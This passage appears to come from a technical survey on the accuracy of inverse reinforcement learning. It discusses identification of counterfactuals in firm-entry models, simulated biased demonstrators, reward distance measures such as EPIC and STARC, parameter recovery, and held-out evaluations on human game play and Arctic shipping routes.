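Both the bounds and the simulations assume that the soft model is correct. In the four-part formula, they cover the distance from $\hat r$ to $r_{\text{model}}$ but not the distance from $r_{\text{model}}$ to the true reward. The short-sighted walker shows how large that second distance can be. Suppose the analyst has unlimited data and an exact solver, and knows that the reward is 1 for going home and 1.5 for each of the second and third segments. With a discount factor close enough to 1 to ignore, every term in the bound is zero. But the soft model assumes that the walker counts all three segments, so the analyst must infer a reward of 0 for the first segment to bring the total to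 3. The true reward for that segment is 1.5. If the trail later closes after the first segment, the model predicts that the walker will set out 27% of the time, but the walker does so 62% of the time.

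## Calculations and simulations in which the true reward is known

Researchers can measure the full error in an inferred reward by inventing the demonstrator. They choose a reward and a decision model, compute or simulate the resulting behaviour, give only that behaviour to the inference method, and compare the inferred reward with the one they chose. An invented demonstrator may not resemble anyone real, so these studies are better evidence of what can go wrong, and how badly, than of how often it does.

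### A subsidy for new firms

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) describes a hypothetical firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Demand changes at random between high, medium and low, and an active firm earns an operating profit of 13.5, 6 or 0.17 respectively and pays a fixed cost of 5.5. A firm that enters pays 9 and earns nothing until the next period. A firm that leaves sells its equipment for a scrap value of 10. The firm follows the soft model, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a noise scale of 1.

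The analyst knows the exact probability of every choice, how demand moves, the discount factor and the operating profits. The analyst does not know the entry cost, the fixed cost or the scrap value, and cannot determine all three from behaviour. Analysts usually assume that one of them is zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to justify, because data on entry costs and scrap values are extremely rare.

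The table compares the true payoffs with those inferred under two such assumptions. All the rows from the third onwards are for medium demand.

| | True payoffs | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for entering | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Payoff for staying active | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of entering, no subsidy | 87.48% | 87.48% | 87.48% |
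| Chance of entering, fixed subsidy of 0.9 | 90.27% | 90.27% | 90.27% |
| Chance of entering, entry cost cut by 10% | 90.27% | 87.31% | 99.84% |
| Chance of staying active, entry cost cut by 10% | 69.59% | 81.44% | 0.44% |
| Gain to a firm outside the market from the 10% cut | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

Both wrong payoff functions are shaped versions of the true one. Assigning a potential of 10 to being in the market reduces the scrap value to 0 and changes the entry payoff to −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. A potential of −110 raises the scrap value to 120 and lowers the entry payoff to −113.5. The second potential is so large because a fixed cost of 5.5 in every period, forever, has a present value of 5.5/(1 − 0.95) = 110, so ignoring that cost distorts the one-off payoffs by about twenty times its per-period amount.

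A fixed subsidy adds 0.9 to the entry payoff under all three payoff functions, and the forecasts are the same. A 10% cut in the true entry cost is also worth 0.9, so its true effect is identical. But an analyst who assumed no scrap value believes that a firm receives 0.5 for entering, so the 10% cut shrinks that payment and acts as a small tax. This analyst forecasts fewer entries and a loss for the firm. An analyst who assumed no fixed cost thinks the cut is worth 11.35. In that model a firm can collect 120 by exiting and re-enter for about 102, so the analyst expects almost every active firm to leave when demand is medium.

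Neither analyst made a computational error or lacked data, and both would get the best possible held-out score. The size of their mistakes depends on the numbers Kalouptsidi and colleagues chose for the example. The direction of the first analyst's mistake is more worrying than its size, since a government relying on that analyst would conclude that its subsidy discourages entry.

### Which forecasts survive

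Some forecasts are right even when the analyst has the wrong reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues call a counterfactual identified if every reward that fits the observed behaviour gives the same answer to it. They consider changes in payoffs that leave the available actions, the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise alone, and whose new payoffs are linear in the old ones apart from fixed additions. They prove that the predicted behaviour is identified for all possible dynamics exactly when the new reward has the form

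$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \lambda\, r(s,a) + L + g(s,a)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a single number that multiplies every payoff, $L$ is a single number added to every payoff, and $g(s,a)$ is an amount for each state and action that the analyst can specify without knowing the reward.

Shaping explains why these changes are safe. Suppose the analyst has inferred $r$ plus a shaping term with potential $\Phi$. Multiplying everything by $\lambda$ turns this term into a shaping term with potential $\lambda\Phi$, and adding $g$ does not change it. The result is still a shaped version of the correct new reward, so it predicts the correct behaviour. Adding $L$ has no effect on choices. But if the analyst multiplies only the entry payoff by 0.9, the part of the shaping term in the entry payoff shrinks while the part in the scrap value stays the same, so the two parts no longer cancel.

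The same check works for other kinds of change.

- Removing an action is safe if the remaining actions keep their payoffs and dynamics, because the shaping terms for those actions still cancel.
- Adding an action is usually unsafe. The new action's payoff has to be a weighted average of existing payoffs, and its dynamics have to match that average.
- Changing the dynamics is usually unsafe, as the locked door showed, but there are useful exceptions. In the firm example, suppose the three levels of demand become equally likely in every period. All three payoff functions then correctly predict that 86.97% of outside firms will enter. The disputed payoffs depend only on whether the firm is in the market, and the change in demand does not affect how the firm gets in or out.
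- Giving one group the payoffs of another is usually unsafe. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add a second market with a true entry cost of 6 and ask what would happen if the first market had the same cost. The true improvement is 3. It appears to be 1.1 to an analyst who assumes no scrap value in either market, and 50.5 to one who assumes no fixed cost. Their forecasts for entry at medium demand are 90.83% and 100%, while the truth is 95.08%.

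These results often let an analyst tell whether a forecast is safe before fitting anything, though the answer can depend on small differences in how the question is worded. Rust used his model of bus engines to ask how replacement would respond to its cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if this cost may vary with mileage, the predicted response to a percentage increase depends on the normalisation. A forecast for a fixed increase would be safe, provided the analyst can express the increase in the units of the reward, which the known operating profits supply in the firm example.

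A reward that predicts behaviour correctly can still give the wrong forecast of welfare. If a policy doubled every payoff, all the shaped rewards would give the same prediction of what firms do next. But shaping with potential $\Phi$ lowers a state's value by $\Phi$ before the change and by $2\Phi$ afterwards, so the estimated gain is wrong by $\Phi$. The analyst who assumed no fixed cost, and so used a potential of −110, would overstate the gain to each active firm by 110. If a policy instead added fixed amounts to payoffs, the forecasts of both behaviour and welfare would be correct, because the potential would not change.

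The rule assumes that the decision model is correct. It covers errors from choosing the wrong reward among observationally equivalent ones, but not errors that arise because a firm plans only two periods ahead.

### Demonstrators with known biases

To study the effects of assuming a wrong decision model, researchers simulate demonstrators whose mistakes they control. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn how a demonstrator plans instead of assuming it. The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards, and a move sometimes carried them sideways.

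Shah and colleagues made six demonstrators and a noisy version of each, for twelve in all. Of the six, one planned optimally and another was short-sighted. An overconfident one underestimated how likely a move was to go wrong, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The remaining two were hyperbolic discounters. The naive one walked towards a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.

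The researchers represented the unknown planner with a neural network that approximates value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. In one method, they trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how the demonstrator turned a reward into a policy, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. In another, no rewards were known, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and calculating the true reward obtained as a percentage of the maximum.

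Planning with the inferred reward obtained 98.1% of the maximum true reward when the noiseless optimal demonstrator was modelled exactly, and about 87% when the learned planner was used instead. Shah and colleagues attributed the difference to approximation error in the learned planner, and concluded that this error outweighed the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. Neural networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the 87% is a poor guide to what a learned planner could achieve now.

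A more relevant result is in the paper's appendix, where Shah and colleagues report how well each combination of planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after they moved the walls. The results for the noiseless optimal demonstrator are below.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
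| Planner and reward learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted best earned the least reward, and the one that predicted worst earned the most. Anyone choosing among them by held-out accuracy would have picked an almost worthless inferred reward over a nearly perfect one.

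Part of the explanation is that many squares had several equally good moves. A network trained on the demonstrator's choices could have learned which of these moves the demonstrator usually made, which improves prediction but gives no information about the reward. The exact planner could not learn these habits, and its accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing among five moves. The planner might have done better on log loss than on accuracy, but Shah and colleagues do not report log loss.

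The first two rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same network and training procedure. Starting from an optimal planner reduced prediction accuracy by about 9 percentage points but raised the share of reward earned from 2.6% to 88.5%. Without that start, the planner and the reward could both be wrong and still predict well together, which is possible under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The optimal start acts as a normative assumption that the demonstrator is roughly competent.

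The noisy demonstrators show the effect of the opposite mistake, using an exact solver with a wrong decision model. The exact planner's reward earned an average of 96% for the six noiseless demonstrators but only 48% for the six noisy ones. Adding noise to the optimal demonstrator lowered the share of actions predicted correctly only from 25.7% to 24.2%, yet the reward earned just 8.7%. The planner learned from known rewards earned 87% for the noiseless demonstrators and 92% for the noisy ones. Over all twelve, learning the planner did better than exact planning with a fixed model, by 89.5% to 71.9%. Shah and colleagues' conclusion that approximation loses more than it gains therefore holds for the noiseless demonstrators but not for the full set.

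Even the good scores somewhat overstate how accurate the inferred rewards are. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a planner can score almost perfectly by going there and staying. The other six rewards could be badly wrong without affecting the score much.

### How fast the error grows

Hong and colleagues, whose theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward by the error in the decision model, tested whether the inferred reward becomes gradually less accurate as the decision model does. Their first demonstrators crossed small grids towards a goal with a reward of 3. A nearer waypoint gave a reward of 1 but trapped any demonstrator that stopped there. Lava also trapped them and gave no reward, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The analyst had to infer only the goal's reward and assumed the soft model,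 while the demonstrator underestimated either the risk of slipping or the discount factor.

A demonstrator who underestimates the risk heads for the distant goal too often, while a short-sighted one settles for the waypoint too often. With either bias, a small divergence between the assumed and actual policies produced a small error in the inferred value of the goal, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. Hong and colleagues computed the demonstrator's visits exactly, so the errors did not come from random variation in the data.

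The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a pad. Here the unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning to play.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumes good play would infer that they were aiming for a pad closer to the middle. When the researchers mixed the near-optimal model with the imitation of the players in varying proportions, the inferred position became more accurate as the mixture approached the players' behaviour.

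This is encouraging, but only for a narrow kind of problem. The analyst already knows that the player wants to land on a pad and has to find only one number. Shaping cannot interfere, because the set of allowed rewards contains no shaped versions of the true one. The experiment with people also improves the decision model by mixing in a policy learned from the players, in a game whose goal the researchers set. An analyst who does not know what people are aiming for cannot build that policy for each possible reward, and cannot measure how far the assumed decision model is from the truth.

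### An ant with two disabled legs

With a simulated demonstrator, researchers can also change the environment and test whether the inferred reward still works. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues compared two adversarial methods on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Both methods train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from an imitator's, and train the imitator to fool the classifier.

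In the first method, generative adversarial imitation learning, the classifier's score takes the place of a reward. For a given state and action, the best possible classifier reports

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $d_E$ measures how often the demonstrator is in that state and takes that action, and $d_\pi$ measures the same for the imitator. Both frequencies depend on the dynamics, since an ant with four working legs passes through different positions from an ant with two. The score therefore favours whatever the demonstrator did in its own body. When Fu and colleagues disabled two legs, the ant trained by this method failed completely.

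The other method was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to separate the reward from a shaping term. When trained on the reward this method inferred, the disabled ant developed a new crawling gait.

The experiment shows that the separation can be worth making, even though both methods are designed to match the same demonstrations. The guarantee still requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, so the result does not establish that the separation is usually right. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet those conditions, because what people pay or gain usually depends on their actions.

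### Reconstructing a language model's reward

Language models offer an unusually favourable test, because their developers often train them on a reward that they can inspect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to score well without moving too far from its starting point. If this training succeeds perfectly, the probability of a response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ is

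$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, \exp\{R(x,\tau)/\beta\}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $R$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away, and $Z(x)$ the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the two models' probabilities determine $R/\beta$ up to one constant for each prompt. The whole response counts as a single action, so there are no later steps over which shaping could spread the reward.

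In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) treated five existing reward models as the true rewards and tried to reconstruct each one from behaviour alone. They taught a network to pick out the trained model's response from among several by the starting model (Llama-2-7B in the main experiments). If the network's score captures what training changed, the trained model's response should usually score highest. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels in this comparison, so there is no need to sum over every possible response.

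The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with Spearman rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons, and 89% to 93% of the responses in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's.

Beigi and colleagues warn that high correlation is not enough, because two rewards can match on average and still differ where it matters most for training. For example, suppose the true rewards at 1,000 locations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the inferred reward is correct everywhere except at one location, where the true reward is 0 and the inferred reward is 5. The correlation is about 0.99, but a planner using the inferred reward will go to that location and get 0, when the best of the others is worth around 3.2.

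They therefore trained a new language model from the same starting point on each reconstructed reward. When GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the original trained model, the new model won 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. On the true reward, the new model scored 0.06 to 0.26 lower than the original. In one comparison, the starting model scored 2.15, the original trained model 4.55 and the new one 4.41, so training on the reconstructed reward recovered about 94% of the improvement.

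In this case, ranking the five reward models by Spearman correlation gives the same order as ranking them by how little reward the new model lost. But the retraining used the same settings as the original training, so it did not test what would happen with a weaker penalty or unfamiliar prompts. Direct preference optimisation, which trains without a separate reward model, also came slightly closer to the original, at 4.52. As with the taxi drivers, copying behaviour in familiar conditions did not require an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues wanted one in order to find the features that the trained model exploited to get high scores.

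### Distances between rewards

Correlation can also penalise harmless differences between rewards. In the two-room example, the shaped reward leads to the same behaviour as the true one while the door works, yet the correlation between their four values is −0.44. A fair score has to ignore such differences. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a score of this kind is a pseudometric, meaning that the distance between two different rewards can be zero.

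*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the most widely cited measure of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward into a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes as

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\right]$$

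The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. Subtracting the average reward available in $s$ removes any potential that shaping had deducted there, and adding the discounted average for $s'$ removes the matching bonus. The last term is a constant. The distance between two rewards is then

$$d(r_1, r_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

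where $\rho$ is the correlation between their standard forms. It is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposites. Since correlation ignores scale and added constants, the distance ignores them too.

The 2020 paper proves that the EPIC distance between the inferred reward and the true reward gives an upper bound on the regret of a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward. In its experiments, this distance also predicted how well newly trained policies would do, even in environments not used for inference.

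In the two-room example, the EPIC distance between the shaped reward and the true reward depends on how the bonus is defined. If the bonus depends on the room where the demonstrator ends up, the distance is 0. If the bonus is given for pushing the door, as in the earlier table, the distance is 0.83 with rooms and actions drawn uniformly. EPIC draws the next room independently of the action, so it includes cases in which someone pushes the door and stays in A. This never happens while the door works but always happens once the door is locked, and in that case the two versions of the shaped reward differ.

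Because of this feature, EPIC may also give a poor score to a reward that would work perfectly well in the intended environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward has had no training on impossible transitions, so its values there can be inaccurate and lower its score.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a more recent family of distances. These distances take the dynamics as given, remove both shaping and redistribution among possible outcomes, and rescale the result to a standard size before measuring the difference. Skalse and Abate used one in their work on nearly correct decision models. A STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so a large distance means that the worst-case regret is also large. In the two-room example, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true reward while the door works.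 Locking the door changes the dynamics and makes the distance greater than 0. Researchers who report a STARC distance therefore have to say which environment it applies to.

A researcher can measure regret more directly by training a new policy on the inferred reward and scoring it by the true reward. But the result also depends on the training algorithm, since a failed training run can make a good reward look bad, and on where the researcher tests the new policy.

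Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on mazes and robot tasks in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. On some tasks, they trained new policies with the inferred rewards and tested them in the original environments. On others, they checked whether the rewards could be used to distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. They also computed ordinary correlations between the inferred and true rewards, which averaged between 0.47 and 0.77 over six tasks, depending on the method. Even at a correlation of 0.77, a straight-line relation accounts for only about 59% of the variation in the true reward.

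Some of the remaining variation could be harmless shaping, which ordinary correlation does not remove. Chen and colleagues did not report EPIC or STARC distances, which would settle this. Their two kinds of correlation also sometimes differed. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the method CLARE had a Pearson correlation (which measures straight-line agreement) of 0.51 and a rank correlation of 0.79.

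None of these scores can be computed for a real driver or firm, because each formula includes the true reward. An analyst can compute the distance between the rewards that two methods infer, but this measures agreement, not accuracy. Two analysts who both assume that firms have no scrap value will agree on the entry payoff of 0.5. Retraining has the same limitation in the field, because an analyst can observe what the new policy does but can't calculate its true reward.

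### Parameter recovery

Analysts who work with real data can still run a simulation based on their own model. Psychologists call this parameter recovery, and Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend it as a routine check. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* sets it out in four steps:

1. Fit the model to real participants, which gives a realistic set of parameters.
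2. Simulate behaviour from the model with those parameters, ideally with the same number of choices as in the real data.
3. Fit the model to the simulated behaviour as if the parameters were unknown.
4. Compare the new estimates with the parameters used in the simulation.

*Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a simulated learner with a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 3. The learning rate sets how quickly the learner updates its expectations, and the inverse temperature is one divided by the noise scale. If the method works, fitting the learner's choices should give values close to 0.2 and 3. Researchers normally repeat this over a range of values. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, the correlations between the true and recovered values of two parameters were 0.948 and 0.996 across 200 simulated datasets.

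This tests every step from the data to the best fit. It can show that there are too few choices, that the search gets stuck, or that two parameters have effects too similar to tell apart from the data. According to *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, some parameters of a model may recover well while others do not, so a researcher can learn which estimates are worth interpreting.

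A high correlation between true and recovered values does not rule out a consistent error. Suppose a researcher simulates walkers who plan the whole three-segment trail, then fits their behaviour with the solver that counts only two segments. With enough data, the fitted value per segment is 1.5 times the true value for every walker, but the correlation is still 1. Plotting the recovered values against the true ones would show the error.

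The test catches that error only if the simulation plans more accurately than the fit. If the researcher uses the two-step solver for both, the fit will recover every value perfectly, because it uses the same shortcut that generated the behaviour. Exact planning is worth using for a few simulations where feasible, even when it is too slow for fitting.

Ordinary parameter recovery cannot detect a wrong anchor either. If an analyst assumes no scrap value and simulates firms from the fitted payoffs, those firms will get nothing for their equipment and gain 0.5 by entering. With enough simulated data, the analyst will recover the 0.5 and still predict that a 10% cut in entry costs reduces entry.

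Successful recovery also does not show that the decision model is correct. According to the tutorial on joint models, recovery shows whether a model's results are self-consistent, "whether or not the model is reflective of reality". If real walkers plan two segments ahead and value each segment at 1.5, an analyst who assumes full planning will infer a value of 1. If the analyst then simulates walkers who plan fully and value each segment at 1, the analyst will recover 1 exactly, even though the estimate for the real walkers is a third too low.

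Model recovery is a related check of whether the data can distinguish one decision model from another. The researcher simulates behaviour from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to every simulated dataset, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. In the study of social roles, it selected the correct model every time. On the three-segment trail, it would not reliably select either model, because a full planner with a value of 1 and a two-step planner with a value of 1.5 behave identically. The researcher would learn that the data cannot show how the walkers plan, and could look for trails of different lengths. However, model recovery compares only the candidate models, and real people may decide in a way that none of them describes.

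A researcher can also simulate demonstrators that don't follow the assumed decision model, as Shah and colleagues and Hong and colleagues did. An analyst of the trail could simulate walkers who plan one, two and three segments ahead, fit them all with a model that assumes full planning, and report how far the inferred values are from the true ones. If all the walkers value each segment at 1.5, the inferred values would be 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively.

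## Studies of real demonstrators scored by held-out prediction

Nobody knows the true reward of a pedestrian, a ship's captain or a commercial chatbot, so researchers who study real demonstrators mainly test an inferred reward by how well it predicts held-out behaviour. Some also rerun the fit, compare several methods, or let the fitted model act on its own. Each of these checks usually supports a narrower claim than that the inferred reward is accurate.

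### A much better score with a similar reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports on people playing two computer games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to guide a figure across busy roads to the top of a map. At each step they could wait or move up, down, left or right. They earned points for progress and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the car's colour. In the other game, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake 35 other cars. The faster they drove, the faster they earned points.

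The researchers fitted a separate model to each person and held out whole episodes for testing, using 8 of the 40 shared street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios. This is stricter than holding out random moves, since neighbouring moves in one episode are often nearly identical. However, the player, the rules and the scoring were the same in the training and test episodes.

The baseline was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which assumes that people add up rewards arbitrarily far ahead. The new method trains four policies on one shared reward. On the pedestrian task, each policy counts rewards directly over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10) and uses a learned estimate for everything later. A small network called a router weights the policies in each situation, and the prediction is their weighted average.

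| Method | Infers a reward | Log loss, pedestrian | Accuracy, pedestrian | Log loss, highway | Accuracy, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Yes | 15.67 | 54.9% | 4.42 | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth (5 steps on foot, 12 on the highway) | Yes | 2.11 | 61.0% | 2.68 | 65.4% |
| Four depths, weights fixed within an episode | Yes | 1.66 | 61.7% | 1.74 | 67.5% |
| Four depths, weights vary with the situation | Yes | 1.58 | 64.7% | 1.51 | 71.8% |
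| Behavioural cloning | No | 0.95 | 68.9% | 0.62 | 79.4% |

AIRL's log loss of 15.67 is very high for a model whose first choice was right more than half the time, so it must often have given almost no probability to what the person did. Limiting the depth to five steps produced most of the improvement on the pedestrian task. Letting the depth vary from moment to moment, the method's new idea, lowered the loss only from 1.66 to 1.58.

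Averaging several policies can also improve the score by reducing the loss on actions to which one policy gives a very low probability, which is unrelated to foresight. If one policy gives the recorded action a probability of one in a million and another gives it 20%, an equal mixture of four policies that includes both gives it at least 5%. The loss for that action is then 3.0 or less, compared with 13.8 under the first policy alone. On the highway, the 12-step policy alone had a loss of 2.68, while an equal mixture of all four policies had a loss of about 1.56 in the two training runs that tested this.

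"Depth" in this method is the number of steps of reward that training counts directly before relying on the learned estimate, which is not quite the same as how far ahead a person looks. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were exact, the average training signal would be the same at every depth. The four policies therefore differ because the estimate is imperfect and the training samples are limited, so the method uses a feature of the solver in place of a theory of how people decide. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight.

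For each participant, they also correlated the two methods' rewards for all five actions across the situations in the training data. On the pedestrian task, the average correlation was about 0.75, compared with about 0.80 between runs of the new method with different random seeds and 0.85 between such runs of AIRL. On the highway, the two methods' rewards correlated at 0.86, about the same as reruns of either one. So on the pedestrian task, the log loss fell by a factor of ten while the reward changed only slightly more than it does between reruns of the same method.

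The last stage of fitting trains only the router, with the reward and the four policies frozen, so it can change the held-out loss without changing the reward. On the pedestrian task, that loss was 1.50 when router training stopped early, 1.58 after 500 steps, and 2.20 after 10,000. Guessing evenly among the five actions gives 1.61, so the same reward can score better or worse than guessing, depending on how long the router is trained.

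Shaping had little effect on prediction, as expected from the proofs. In AIRL, the shaping term accounted for about 40% of the variation in the classifier's score on the pedestrian task, but when the researchers removed the term and retrained the model, the log loss did not change significantly on either task.

### Predictors that infer no reward

Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the action directly from the situation, had the lowest log loss on both tasks. No model's expected log loss can be lower than the entropy of the participants' choices, so cloning's loss is an upper limit on that entropy. Apart from sampling error, the entropy of the pedestrians' choices is therefore at most 0.95, and the best reward-based model, with a loss of 1.58, must diverge from their actual policy by at least 1.58 − 0.95 = 0.63 per action.

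Even cruder predictors beat the best reward-based model on the highway. People left the controls alone in 79% of the held-out steps, so always predicting "do nothing" is more accurate than the model, which was right 72% of the time. A predictor that ignores the traffic and always gives each action its average frequency would have a log loss of about 0.77, roughly half the model's 1.51.

These comparisons are evidence that the reward-based models do not fully explain how the participants chose. The inferred reward could still be quite accurate while the planner is poor, as in some of Shah and colleagues' simulations.

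Direct predictors also did best in *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. The study divided the sea into hexagons about 7 km wide, and at each step a ship either stayed put or moved to one of up to six neighbouring hexagons. The models could use ice, wind and waves, the destination's position, and facts about the ship. The test ships did not appear in the training data, which makes this a harder test than predicting new voyages by ships that did.

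Choosing at random among the available moves gave a log loss of 1.90. The reward-based models scored between 1.76 and 1.29, behavioural cloning 1.26, and an LSTM, a network that also uses the earlier part of the voyage, 0.82. The reward-based models were at a disadvantage against the LSTM because they used only the current state. But the gap of 0.44 between the LSTM and behavioural cloning suggests that the state leaves out something important about where a ship is heading. A reward fitted to an incomplete state may include the effects of whatever is missing.

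In neither study would someone who only wanted predictions under familiar conditions need to infer a reward.

### Agreement between runs and methods

Low agreement between reruns is a reason to be wary of interpreting the fine detail of any single run. At a correlation of 0.80, one run's reward leaves about 36% of the variation in the other's unexplained, even though both runs used the same person's data and the same program.

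Close agreement between runs is limited evidence that the inferred reward is accurate. The simplest model in the shipping study assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features. With such a reward, the log-likelihood has no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck, and the fitted weights were almost identical in all three runs (cosine similarity above 0.9999, where 1 means exactly the same direction). Yet this reward predicted worse than any of the others. The agreement shows that the search reliably finds the best weights for this model, but the true reward may not be a weighted sum of these features.

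Agreement between methods is more informative when they are likely to make different mistakes. But Kim and colleagues' two methods both learned from the same episodes, trained a classifier in a similar way, and used a reward network of the same small size. In both, the policies received the game's own reward at the end of an episode, such as a penalty for a collision, in addition to the inferred reward. If any of these shared choices distorts the inferred reward, it can distort both versions in the same way and so increase the correlation between them.

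The fitted policies avoid collisions partly because of the extra penalty the researchers supplied, so the inferred reward alone may understate how much the participants minded being hit.

Kim and colleagues describe the agreement as a measure of consistency. They treat the inferred reward as a description of one participant in one environment, and they neither claim that it is the true reward nor use it under different dynamics.

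They do have evidence that the reward is more than a copy of the action frequencies. They sorted the pedestrian situations into ten types by road position and the closeness of the nearest car. Both methods' rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten types, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. This makes sense if people wanted to get across and waited only because a car was coming. This pattern rules out the most trivial kind of reward, the logarithm of each action's probability, but many other shaped rewards would fit it.

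### What the questionnaires support

The pedestrian participants also filled in a standard anxiety questionnaire. Kim and colleagues found that the more anxious participants were, the less their inferred planning depth varied with the situation (rank correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). After they adjusted for participants' game scores, the correlation was −0.225 (p = 0.108), which could easily be due to chance in a group of 52.

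In a parameter-recovery test, the researchers simulated players who each kept their own overall mix of depths but used it in every situation. When they refitted the router to this behaviour, the correlation with anxiety was still −0.24. The finding may therefore reflect differences in how often people use each depth overall, rather than in how they adjust to the situation.

The result also depends on how long the router trains. The version that predicted best had a correlation with anxiety of only −0.08, whereas the version trained for 10,000 steps predicted much worse and had a correlation of −0.34. Kim and colleagues chose 500 steps using a rule based on prediction and on consistency between training runs, so they did not select the length that gave the strongest result. The best-predicting router hardly varied the depth, which makes its measure of variation noisy and may explain why the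 correlation disappeared. Even so, the model with the best held-out score may not give the best measure of a person's psychology.

The second measure was how much planning depth changed near a vehicle. After adjustment for game score, its correlation with motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, was +0.42 on the highway (p = 0.003) and −0.25 on the pedestrian task (p = 0.080). Kim and colleagues suggest that the signs differ because impulsive people exaggerate the group's overall change, which is towards deeper planning on the highway and shallower planning on foot. This is plausible, but the highway measure was unstable, correlating at only about 0.20 between training runs.

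Together, these correlations are modest evidence that the fitted router captures something about how individuals play. The researchers froze the reward before fitting the router, so the correlations provide no evidence about the reward.

### Whole routes and newly trained agents

Besides predicting the next move in a journey, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested the inferred rewards in two other ways. They used the rewards to generate complete routes, and measured how far each one was from the real route at the point where the two were furthest apart. They also froze each reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and counted how often the agent reached its destination.

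| Reward | Log loss per move | Distance from real route | New agent reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 1.76 | 46 km | 17.5% |
| Neural network (AIRL) | 1.49 | 947 km | 59% |
| Neural network with a hidden variable for each ship | 1.62 | 1,030 km | 59% |

The reward with the worst predictions produced by far the most realistic routes. The neural-network rewards predicted single moves better, but their routes were 12 to 14 times too long. This may be because held-out prediction starts each test from a position the real ship reached, so a model's earlier mistakes don't affect its later predictions.

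The weighted-sum reward failed differently, producing routes that followed the right corridor but never stopped at the destination. A new agent trained on this reward reached the destination 38.5% of the time at first, but only 17.5% after further training, because it learned to loiter in high-reward areas. A better held-out score did not guarantee good results here either. The reward-based model with the best score, 1.29, produced new agents that arrived only 35% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. A version of AIRL with a separate shaping term predicted less well, at 1.43, but its agents arrived 81% of the time.

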